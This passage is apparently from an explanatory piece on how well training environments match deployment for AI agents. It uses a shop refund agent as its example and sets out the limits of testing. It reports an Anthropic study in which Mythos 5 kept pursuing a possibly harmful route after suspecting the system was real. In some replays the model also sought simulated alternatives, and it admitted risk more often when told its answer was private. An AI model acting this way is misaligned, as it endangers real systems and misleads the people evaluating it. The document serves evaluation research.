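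However, the model's stated belief may not drive its behaviour. When Anthropic replayed one step of the Mythos 5 incident with added signs that the system was real, the share of replays in which the model said the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead in about 45% of replays, the same as before. When it was told unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, it stopped pursuing its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

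Asking the model is not a reliable way to estimate q either. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might cause real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, but 27% of the time when assured that its answer would stay private. Replays that vary one clue at a time are more informative because they show what changes the agent's actions as well as its answers.

### What carries over from physical systems

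Engineers can sometimes copy software exactly, without having to estimate a friction coefficient. If the shop runs the same version of its refund program in both environments, with the same settings, data and clock, the program should give the same response to the same command. Engineers can check this by sending recorded requests to both copies and comparing the responses. For that program, they can meet the standard of trajectory matching, which they usually can't meet for a robot.

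Engineers can't copy customers into the training environment, and privacy rules may prevent them from copying the customers' data. Other companies' services may also change without notice. Some differences have to be deliberate. An exact copy of a refund program, including its bank connection, would make real payments during training, so the engineers have to replace the bank with a simulated one and then check how closely its errors and delays match the real bank's.

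Even an accurate detail may not convince an agent that its environment is real. When Mythos 5 saw the year 2026 on the systems it reached, it took this as a sign that they were staged, although the date was correct.

In software, a small mismatch between training and deployment often causes a large error. A robot arm trained with slightly wrong friction may miss its target by a few millimetres, but an agent that learned to enter refunds in pounds will pay a hundredth of the right amount if the real service expects pence. Many robots are safer when they move slowly, but slowing the agent down doesn't help here. Limiting the size of each refund, or requiring a person to approve large ones, is closer in effect to a robot's speed limit.

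The statistics of rare failures apply unchanged to language-model agents, including the need for independent trials. Software tests are quick to repeat, but a thousand conversations with the same simulated customer provide much less evidence about the failure rate than a thousand with different customers.

Software engineers can also change the deployment environment more freely to match the one used in training. If the agent was trained with a refund limit of £50 and no access to other customers' accounts, the shop can put the same restrictions on the agent's production account. If the shop later raises the limit or connects a new tool, it has to repeat the tests.
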